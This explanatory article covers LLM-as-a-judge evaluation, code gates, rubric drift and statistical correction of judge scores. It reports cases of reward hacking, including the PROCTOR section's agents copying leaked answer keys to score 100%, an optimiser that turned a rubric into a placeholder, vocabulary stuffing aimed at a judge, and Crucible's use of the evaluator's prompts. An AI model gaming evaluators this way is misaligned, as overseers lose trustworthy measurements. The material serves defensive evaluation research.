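Some of a judge's mistakes concern plain facts that code can check. If an answer tells a customer they have 60 days to return a kettle but the shop's policy allows 30, a few lines of code can catch the mismatch, however well the rest of the answer reads. A deterministic gate is a pass-or-fail check, run by code, whose rejection no judge can overrule.

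### Why a penalty is weaker than a gate

Developers often add a code check to the judge's score as one more term. Suppose the shop takes 2 points off the judge's mark out of 10 when an answer states a wrong figure. If the judge gives 9 to a polished answer with the wrong return period, that answer still scores 7. Training then favours it over a plain, correct answer that scored 6. A gate would have rejected the polished answer for failing the check, before the two scores were compared.

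*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) works through the same problem in reinforcement learning. If the judge's term has a weight of 0.5, and the judge gives 0.4 to a program that code has rejected as broken, the program still receives a reward of 0.2. GRPO then reinforces broken programs whenever 0.2 is above the group's average, which is likely if most of the group receives nothing. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to zero for any output that fails the check, or using the judge only to break ties among outputs that pass. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) applies the first idea to chess by giving illegal moves the minimum reward and scoring only legal moves for quality.

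*Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains agents for educational tasks, puts the gate into a formula:

R = (1 − C)(0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J).

If code finds a critical violation, such as corrupted saved data, the reward is zero and the judge isn't called. Otherwise, the reward combines the judge's score with code's scores for what the agent's tools did and for the order of its steps. The judge's score counts for only 30% of the reward.

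*CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by a series of yes-or-no checks, so that one failure brings it to zero. Multiplying by zero works only if rewards are never negative, because otherwise it would raise the reward of a bad output. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this problem by cancelling only positive rewards. If an image contains a known exploit, a reward of +1.5 drops to 0, but a reward of −1 stays at −1. An image without the exploit earns nothing extra, so the check does not give the model a new target.

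These formulas work the same way whether code or a language model makes the check. If a language model decides whether the exploit occurred, a persuasive output can still get past the veto, so the veto isn't a deterministic gate.

### What code can check, and when

| Gate | What the code tests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The answer has every required field | Whether the fields contain anything useful |
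| Length | The answer has at most 200 words | Whether it includes the next step |
| Exact figures | Prices and deadlines match the shop's records | Whether they answer the question |
| Citation | The policy page it cites exists | Whether the page supports the claim |
| Tests, for programs | The program passes its test suite | Whether the tests cover what the user wanted |

A developer can use code to check data before it enters training. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeVerse*, converted 178,238 recorded design sequences for solid parts into programs. Of these, 174,981 compiled and 174,177 produced a valid solid. Removing exact duplicates left 128,201 programs, and no judge influenced that count. The LLM-jp-4 developers also checked data before training, with a rule that excluded preference pairs of very unequal length.

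A gate can also apply to the final score. The shop could count any answer with a wrong deadline as a loss in the final comparison, whatever the judge preferred. A gate on the training data keeps the model from learning from the undeserved credit the judge gives such answers. The judge could still give that credit in the final comparison, and the second gate keeps it out of the reported score.

The third place for a code check is before a developer accepts a change to a prompt, a rubric or a model. *Local-First RSI* (2026) compared a code gate with an LLM judge at this point, using decoy changes designed to win a judge's approval without improving the work, for example by adding self-praise. A judge with 32 billion parameters kept the decoy in 8 of 11 trials, and the code gate kept none. Because the decoys targeted the judge's weakness, the result is weak evidence of how often either gate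 would make a mistake on an ordinary change.

### How much of the error a gate removes

In the worked example, the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.75. Suppose this error is the sum of two independent parts. One depends on things that code can check, such as invented deadlines, and has a standard deviation of 0.45. The other depends on things that code can't check, such as a confident tone, and has a standard deviation of 0.6. The variances of independent errors add, so 0.45² + 0.6² = 0.75².

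Suppose a gate screens answers in both training and evaluation, and the answers it passes no longer differ in the checkable part. The standard deviation of the judge's score falls from 1.25 to √(1² + 0.6²) = 1.17. The best of four answers that pass the gate scores 1.03 × 1.17 = 1.20 above average.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Gain in checkable error | 0.17 | 0 |
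| Gain in uncheckable error | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gain the judge reports | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| Overstatement | 56% | 36% |

(The totals are exact before rounding.) The gate cuts the inflation from 0.46 to 0.32. It also improves the training data, because invented deadlines no longer influence the judge's choices. Removing them slightly raises the uncheckable error, however, because a confident tone now decides more of those choices.

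The improvement in quality depends on replacing the answers that the gate rejects. If the shop samples four answers, loses one to the gate and picks the best of the other three, the gain in quality is only 0.73, which is less than without a gate. (This assumes, as before, that error and quality are unrelated. In practice answers with invented deadlines are probably worse, so removing them would help more.)

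### PROCTOR, a loop in which code has the last word

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system that improves the prompts of AI agents without changing model weights, mostly for reviewing contracts and checking compliance. The evidence comes from ten sets of test cases, most with fewer than 20 cases.

PROCTOR divides the work so that no language model can both propose a change and approve it. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the changes. If S is the current prompt, p a proposed change and S ⊕ p the changed prompt, the rule is:

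- apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1;
- keep p only if R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

M is 1 if a change to the prompt passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. If M is 0, the Teacher's approval makes no difference. The mechanical checks normally allow one new example and two edits. They reject any instruction to read files or run commands, and they require that the changed prompt still parse and keep its output format.

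Wahi arrived at this design after a series of failures. In an early prototype, an optimiser rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected ratings, and the evaluation code silently filled in a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best version. A code check that rejected replies without ratings would have prevented this.

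In other early runs, agents found saved answer keys in their working folder and copied them. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% once Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. One faulty test case revealed the copying because it required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, an answer no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such impossible cases deliberately, calls them canaries, and audits any run with a perfect score. Canaries expose leaked answers well, but an agent that has only learned which phrases earn high scores from a judge can raise its score substantially without reaching 100% and triggering an audit.

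PROCTOR also freezes a set of held-out cases at the start, and the models that propose and review changes never see them. On the largest set, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation. The support is weak, because the held-out gain amounts to two more cases passed, and repeating an unchanged test often moved the result by one case.

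Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions by the gates:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| The rubric became a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six changes that were later reverted, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Evidently, reading a change to a prompt isn't enough to tell what it will do.

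The total of 13 is less impressive than it looks. It includes the placeholder rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's written instructions allowed three per change but the gate allowed only one.

The second half of the rule is called "deterministic", but it also depends partly on an LLM judge. Code compares the two pass rates, but the judge decides which of the free-form contract cases pass. In one run, an optimiser filled every explanation with a judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while the agent got no better at finding defects. A rule that keeps any change with an equal or higher pass rate would keep this change.

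Wahi acknowledges other limits. The Teacher is itself an LLM judge, and the text it reviews is written to persuade it. After a rejection, the optimiser can try three times and can see the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher rather than to write a better prompt. All the models came from one family. Wahi leaves the question of how well PROCTOR improves agents to a separate paper.

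### Gates on changes to a rubric

A rubric can drift even if no one is optimising against it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models review rubrics for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds. The rubrics were checklists for security reports, and a report had to satisfy every item to pass. After Claude Opus 5.5 revised a hand-written rubric, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, largely because the new version required advice on fixing the problems, which was not part of the task.

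Letting the model test its own rubric didn't help. In a separate attempt to repair a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports, the model wrote test reports and decided which should pass. The judge agreed with the model on at least 71 of the 72 test reports in every round, but the rubric's pass rate for correct reports stayed at 5.6%. The model had written the "good" test reports to its own standard, which included giving advice. If a developer used such a rubric to train a model from the same family, the reward would partly measure agreement with that family's preferences.

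Asgari and colleagues therefore tested four gates that accept or reject revisions by fixed rules. Three of the gates use labelled reports. When several checks fail the same report, the researchers divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Here it gives equal shares, so if three checks fail a report, each is responsible for a third.

| Gate | What it blocks | Where it fell short |
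|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Revisions that lose two or more correct verdicts of either kind on labelled reports | Accepted one that cut correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% on other cases |
| Provenance | Changes to checks that came from people or labels, and new checks that fail over half of all reports | Let in new checks that wrongly failed a minority |
| Shapley | Deleting the only check that catches some flawed report, or adding one that helps fail a correct report | Lost a check for omissions, because each type of case had only one labelled example |
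| Shapley and provenance together | Everything the previous two block | Missed a rewritten check that its text matching treated as new |

The combined gate kept nine of ten series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality. It did worse on a human-labelled set of summaries, where the share of accurate summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 68.6% with the gate and to 58.8% without one.

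The rules are code, but their inputs are an LLM judge's answers to each check. The gates work because both the labels and the checks they protect come from outside the model that revises the rubric. Replaying the combined gate with three judges gave similar results, though all three were Claude models.

### Code that limits a visual judge

Gao and colleagues let code overrule a judge in both directions. In their system, an AI agent writes a program that builds a 3D object, and a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro scores rendered images of it. Code measures the object directly, for instance to find out whether its parts touch. The score is

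s = min(u, max(0, Σ wₖsₖ − D)),

where sₖ is the judge's mark on criterion k, wₖ is that criterion's weight, D is the total penalty for defects, and u is the lowest cap set by any failed check or unmet requirement.

One agent had to build a three-legged wooden stool. Its first version had six disconnected parts, some of them floating up to 212 mm from the rest, and scored 0.41. The code reported how far to move each part, and the next two versions scored 0.84 and 0.93. The last version's base was 34 cm wide instead of 38, so it met only five of the six mandatory requirements, which capped its score at 0.6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.93.

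A cap is a compromise between a gate and a penalty. A laptop whose lid cuts into its base can score no more than 0.60, however good it looks, but it can still score higher than a structurally sound object that the judge scores at 0.55.

When an object passes the connection check, the code normally cancels any claim by the judge that parts are floating. This removes false alarms, but if the check misses a gap, the code also discards the judge's correct complaint.

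Code checks can themselves make a test circular, as Gao and colleagues' final evaluation shows. Their agent could use spatial checks while it worked, and similar checks then capped the scores. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent, the system scored 86.6 out of 100, a lead of 49 points over Claude Design, a commercial product that scored 37.4. When the researchers left out the caps, the penalties and the criterion for scale, the lead shrank to about 26 points. People preferred the new system's objects in 91% of comparisons, so the lead was real, but its size depended heavily on checks that only the new system had been built to pass.

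### Leaving the judge out of the final score

For some tasks, code can do all the grading. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge criticise a model's answers and let the model revise them. They scored the revisions with code because a second judge might have shared the first one's errors.

One test used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that code can verify, such as a word limit. The other used GSM8K and its answer key. Neither test changed any weights. The table gives the percentage of requirements met or problems solved after one round of revision.

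| Feedback to the model | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 88 |
| Judge that saw only the answer | 70 | 85 |
| Judge that also saw the task | 88 | 86 |
| "Revise", with no criticism | 87 | 69 |
| The checker's own findings | 90 | 91 |

On IFEval, feedback from the judge that saw only the answer led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331 that it had already met. In a smaller run with three rounds, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. If a developer had asked the same judge to grade the revisions, the scores might well have shown progress, since the model had made the changes the judge asked for.

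The checker's findings were the best feedback in both tests. On GSM8K they were the only feedback that clearly helped, although a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved the answers when it saw the problems. But the advantage of code is limited to what it measures. For example, an IFEval response can meet its word limit and include every required keyword but still give poor advice.

### What gets past a gate, and what it wrongly stops

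Gates catch only the problems their authors listed. Wahi's scan for instructions to use tools looks for known phrasings, so a new phrasing gets through. If the shop's gate checks only return periods and prices, a model can still make up the length of a guarantee.

A model can also pass a check without doing what the check was for. Gao and colleagues require a minimum number of triangles in an object's surface as a sign of detail. The first stool had 1,572 against a minimum of 2,450, and an agent could make up the difference by dividing flat surfaces into smaller triangles, which nobody would notice. Similarly, the shop's model could add a link to a real but irrelevant policy page to every answer. Checks like these need a judge or a person to decide whether the content is worth anything.

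Strict checks also reject good work. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a rule-based checker that rejected a correct mathematical answer, f(x) = 2x, because of its formatting. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, accepted that answer but also gave credit for incomplete ones. Wahi's system had a similar fault. It compared the passage an agent quoted with a reference passage and required at least half of the distinct words across the two to appear in both. If the reference has 40 distinct words and the agent quotes only the 15 that matter, the overlap is 15/40 = 0.375, so a correct answer fails.

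A code check that wrongly rejects short quotations and unusual formats does so every time, so the model learns to avoid them, just as it would learn a judge's preferences. A developer can look for this by having people read a sample of the rejected outputs.

The judge still ranks every answer that passes the code checks. In the worked example, the part of its error that code cannot check adds 0.32 to the reported gain when the shop picks the best of four answers, and 0.53 when it picks the best of fourteen. The 0.53 is more than the 0.46 that the judge's error added with four answers and no code checks.

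## Why the remedies together leave part of the problem, and what human judgement adds

A developer can use all three remedies at once. The table below adds them one at a time to the worked example, in which the shop samples four answers to each question and trains on the best.

| Set-up | Real gain | Error counted as gain | Reported gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge, familiar cases, no code checks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.29 | 56% |
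| With a code gate | 0.88 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 36% |
| With the gate, on new types of case | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 46% |
| With the gate, on new types, graded by an excluded panel | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 23% |

(The totals are exact before rounding.)

The gate removes the part of the judge's error that code can check. On new types of case, the model keeps 70% of its gain in quality and 90% of its increase in error. The panel then repeats half of the remaining error. The error in the reported figure falls from 0.46 to 0.14, but the figure is still 23% too high.

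These inputs are all illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. The overstatement would be 9% if the panel repeated a fifth of the remaining error, and 37% if it repeated four-fifths. As before, testing on new types increases the overstatement, which would be 18% if the shop used only the gate and the panel and measured the gain on familiar cases. The new types are still worth testing because a customer with a new kind of problem gets a benefit of 0.62, not 0.88.

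### Why some error is likely to remain

The argument for a remainder rests on three premises:

1. The judges on an excluded panel are language models too, and they share some of the training judge's errors.
2. If the panel grades with the training rubric, it misses whatever the rubric leaves out.
3. If the developer keeps using the panel's scores to choose between versions, the panel's own errors get into the model.

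Good evidence suggests that LLM judges tend to share errors, but it is hard to tell whether a particular panel is free of them. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's guidance on auditing LLM judges, which recommends running at least two models on the same output, partly to spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Disagreement between two judges shows that something is wrong, but if both overrate warm openings, they will agree throughout training and the comparison will not reveal the error.

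*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) tries a more ambitious correction, which uses no human labels and instead combines three or more imperfect measurements of the same items. If three judges make unrelated mistakes, the pattern of their agreement reveals how often each is wrong. The method allows for features of the items, such as difficulty, that make every judge err more often. Once those features are accounted for, the errors must be independent, and the paper recommends human labels where this is hard to believe. It seems hard to believe for judges that have learned similar tastes from similar text, and the method would count their shared tastes as accuracy.

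Shared error can also affect the evidence for a remedy. In Wahi's work on code gates, human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The agreement figures for that set therefore mostly measure how well one model agrees with another.

The problem with the rubric is easier to avoid. The panel can compare answers without the rubric, which reversed its preference in one medical experiment, or people can write a separate rubric for the final test. Without a rubric, though, the panel's choices depend more on its own preferences, including any it shares with the training judge.

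### How repeated use turns a panel into a training signal

Choosing one version of a model by a panel's score adds only a little of the panel's error, but the error grows as the choice is repeated. Suppose the shop makes ten versions of its model each week. Their quality and the amount by which the panel overrates them each have a standard deviation of 0.05. Keeping the version with the highest panel score raises both quality and the panel's error by an average of 0.054.

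That is tiny, but if each week's versions all start from the previous week's winner and vary just as much, the two gains add up. After ten weeks the panel's scores show an improvement of 1.09, half of which is error. The 0.54 from the panel's error is more than the 0.46 that the training judge's error originally added, even though the panel's verdicts were never used to label examples.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) shows that selection alone can exploit a judge. On a real coding task, a process that repeatedly kept the outputs a judge scored highest, with no access to the correct results, ended up gaming the judge in both of two runs. Having the judge commit to its own answer first, the remedy Zhou found for maths problems, removed the effect on that task. On a task the judge couldn't solve, the same remedy made the outcomes worse in both runs.

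Some of the inflation from repeated selection is plain luck. The winning version may have happened to suit the particular test questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose a procedure against it:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a fresh pool of test questions and split it in two at random.
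3. Use one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and the other to score the weighted result.
4. Repeat with many different splits and average the results.

In tests on prompts for eleven open-weight models answering MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, reporting the winning prompt's own score could overstate its performance enough to change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

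Luck was the main danger with MMLU-Pro because it has an answer key. When a panel does the scoring, it scores both parts of every split, so a version that won because the panel overrates its style will do well on both. Fresh questions remove the luck but not this bias, which only a different grader can remove. The shop could reserve a second panel for a single final test.

### A field case from search evaluation

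Search researchers can observe much of this directly, because in competitions such as TREC both people and LLM judges grade the same systems. Dietz describes a "co-adaptation spiral" in four steps:

1. Researchers show that a judge ranks existing systems much as people do.
2. Developers build similar judges into new systems, because doing so improves them.
3. The new systems increasingly produce what the judge recognises, and its scores no longer track human judgement.
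4. Companies and researchers adopt systems that only appear to be better.

The second step is well documented. People judged that UMBRELA's labels improved search results, and Clarke and Dietz report a competition entry that used an LLM to re-sort the organisers' baseline results. The re-sorting moved the baseline from 9th to 4th in the human ranking and from 7th to 3rd in the automatic one.

The same team built another entry to exploit the automatic grading. It pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had an LLM compare the best ones in pairs. This entry ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under human judgement. Both of the team's entries used a language model to order documents, but the automatic ranking was far too high for this one and about right for the other. Dietz gives no example of the spiral's last step, in which people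 adopt an inferior system.

### How much inside knowledge is worth

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far a system can raise its score by knowing how the judge works. Systems wrote reports with citations in answer to 19 requests. For each request, human assessors working without a language model had written a list of "nuggets", which are questions a good report should answer, with their correct answers. An automatic evaluator running on Llama 3.3 70B then checked each sentence of a report for nuggets and for support from its citation.

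The researchers built a report writer called Crucible and gave it different parts of the evaluation. With the evaluator's prompts, Crucible could test its sentences before submitting them and delete those that failed.

| What Crucible was given | Change in the automatic scores |
|---|---|
| The prompt that checks citations | Citation support up 18–20% |
| The prompt that checks for nuggets | Nuggets per sentence up 11–140%, depending on the report's length |
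| The human-written nuggets | Share of nuggets covered up 44–59% |
| The nuggets and the prompts | 0.97–0.99 out of 1 on all measures |

The last two rows are a limiting case, since a system is unlikely to guess every nugget exactly. They also show that human authorship alone doesn't protect a test, because the nuggets were entirely human work and still stopped being a useful measure once the system had them.

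How much the reports improved is less clear. The researchers compared two reports on one topic, one from basic Crucible and one made with the nuggets and prompts, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the second report's citations more faithful. In TREC's 2025 competition, the citation filter raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the approaches that used it scored 0.97 or more. On a related task where people checked the citations, the methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores were too close to the maximum to give much indication of which method was best.

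*DoGMaTiQ*, by some of the same researchers, including Dietz, gives a partial answer. It generates nuggets automatically from the source documents and uses them to grade reports. Ten of the 59 systems it graded used Crucible, running on Llama. When Llama also generated the nuggets, those ten received inflated scores and formed a separate cluster. The cluster disappeared when Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the nuggets instead. The resulting system ranking's correlation with one based on human-written nuggets (Kendall's τ) was 0.734 with Claude's nuggets and 0.319 with Llama's.

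Grounding the nuggets in documents and changing the model family protected the evaluation. But the researchers expect that running Crucible on Claude would bring the cluster back, so the protection depends on which models the graded systems use. Claude may also simply have written better nuggets. Against a ranking made entirely by people, the two sets of nuggets did equally well overall, at 0.505, although Claude's were better at ordering the top systems.

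### Can every safeguard be built into the system?

Dietz argues that ensembles of judges, hidden labels and varied prompts eventually fail because developers can build each of them into the systems being graded. The argument is most convincing for public competitions, where the organisers can't control what entrants build. The shop is in a better position because it decides whether to train on its panel. The panel loses its value only if the shop trains on it or buys a model that someone else trained on similar judges.

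Dietz argues that human judgement cannot be embedded in a system in the same way. That claim needs qualifying, because developers can build in any judgement that people have already recorded. They routinely train models on human preferences, and Crucible made very good use of human-written nuggets. But developers can't build in a judgement that nobody has made yet, on an answer the new model has only just written.

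### Why old human labels go out of date

A human anchor is a set of fresh human judgements on the current model's outputs. The shop may feel that it already has one, because people checked the judge before training began. Suppose they found that the judge passed 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses these rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate:

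share of good answers = (pass rate − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers).

After training, the judge passes 77% of the new model's answers. With the error rates from the old labels, the formula gives (0.77 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 79%. But the model has learned to produce what the judge overrates, and the judge now passes 30% of its bad answers. With the current rates, the formula gives (0.77 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 72%. Correcting with the old labels therefore raised the estimate from 77% to 79% when it should have lowered it to 72%.

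In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this with two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered MMLU-Pro questions, whose known answers replaced human labels. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
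| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected with labels on each model's own answers | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did considerably better with Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models therefore made the result much worse, and the 95% interval around the estimate of −33.0 was far from the true value. With a judge this poor, fresh labels on each model's own answers got the direction right but still made the lead three times too large.

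The judge's error rates differed between these two models even though neither had been trained on its scores. Training a model on those scores is another reason the error rates might change.

### Correcting the judge's average with 200 labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average without anyone having to know what the judge overrates. For the shop, it works like this:

1. The judge grades 4,800 of the new model's answers and passes 77%.
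2. The shop draws another 200 of the model's answers at random. People grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge grades them too.
3. People pass 140 of the 200 and the judge passes 151, so the judge is too generous by 11 answers, or 5.5 percentage points.
4. The shop subtracts this from the judge's average: 77% − 5.5% = 71.5%.

The estimate is the judge's average verdict on the large set minus the average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the labelled set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that it is unbiased whatever the sizes of the two sets. Because the labelled set is a random sample, it contains the judge's errors in the same proportions as the full set, apart from chance, so the correction works even if other judges share those errors.

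With only 200 human labels, the estimate is still subject to chance. If the judge passes 133 of the 140 good answers and 18 of the 60 bad ones, the 95% margin of error is about ±5.0 percentage points, compared with ±6.4 from the human labels alone. Using the judge therefore makes the 200 labels as informative as about 325 would be without it.

To measure improvement, the shop also needs labels on the old model's answers. If the two models are tested on separate samples with similar margins of error, the margin on the difference between them is about ±7 points, so a real improvement of 5 points could easily go undetected. Using the same questions for both models would usually narrow this margin.

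The number of labels a developer needs depends on what they want to estimate. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable below that, but it was estimating five regression coefficients at once. For simpler comparisons, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets a minimum of 15. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the square of its correlation with human labels is below 0.2, and worth using if it is at least 0.4, as it is for the shop's judge (0.48).

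Arawjo also warns against testing for differences on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with several common measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge that agrees closely with people gives less noisy scores, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

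The method also works for search engines, but it needs adjusting because people label single documents, while the usual measures score a whole list of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes this adjustment and tests it on a public benchmark and in a trial in a working product.

### The limit on what a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that even a good judge cannot reduce the number of human labels needed from, say, 10,000 to 200 when the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge. This is the case where developers would most like to use fewer labels.

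They consider pass-or-fail grading with a random sample of true labels and any number of judge verdicts. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones on the model's answers. The best unbiased correction can make each true label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2. The shop's 200 labels could then be worth 400 at best, even if the judge graded a million answers.

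A high agreement rate doesn't solve this problem. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge with high agreement can also be biased. With 85% agreement, its average score can be as much as 15 points too high or too low, so in the worst case two models would have to differ by more than 30 points before the judge was certain to rank them correctly.

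In tests with pass-or-fail verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem doesn't cover the shop's example, because the judge assesses 87.5% of the answers correctly and only about 70% of the answers are good. Even there, the judge increased the value of the labels by a factor of only 1.6.

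Exceptions arise when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Choosing which answers to label by a better method than random sampling may also help a little. Customer advice might partly qualify, since checking a return period against the policy is easier than writing a helpful reply, but code can do that check without a judge.

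### Objections to relying on people

Human judges are slow and expensive, and their results are hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that executives face, argues that human evaluation is the best method for open-ended tasks but concedes that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Newer models also become harder to add over time, as the organisers lose access to the original experts. Having people judge only a small random sample in each development cycle reduces the cost, but the shop can't save more by reusing last year's labels, for the reasons above. It also can't use this year's labels both to choose its best version and to report that version's score, because the winner's curse applies to human scores too.

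Human raters also have biases, and statistical correction replaces the judge's error with theirs. If the shop's raters also give too much credit to warm openings, the corrected figure will include that credit. Like another excluded judge, the raters may share some of the training judge's errors. There is some reason to expect less overlap than between two models, since in the test of plain and formatted answers described earlier, the two human annotators favoured formatting much less than most of the judges did. And for some qualities, such as whether a customer finds the advice clear, people's opinions are a large part of what the shop is trying to measure.

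A rater who only approves a model's verdict adds very little. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a blog post on choosing judges, treats this as the main unsolved problem, because careful checking is tedious and people drift into approving whatever they see. It suggests that people do the first step, such as deciding which facts an answer must contain, and that a model then do the repetitive matching.

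The hardest objection is that the model may know more than the rater. Support staff can tell whether a reply about a kettle is clear, but many of them couldn't say whether a heating pad is safe for a customer with a pacemaker. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to crowdworkers. If the workers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model, their labels are much less useful than true ones.

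Sometimes the shop can hire a specialist, or wait for an outcome, such as whether the customer got a working kettle or had to write again. If no rater knows the answer and no outcome reveals it, human labels are another imperfect score. If the judge is more accurate than those labels, correcting it to match them would make the estimate worse.
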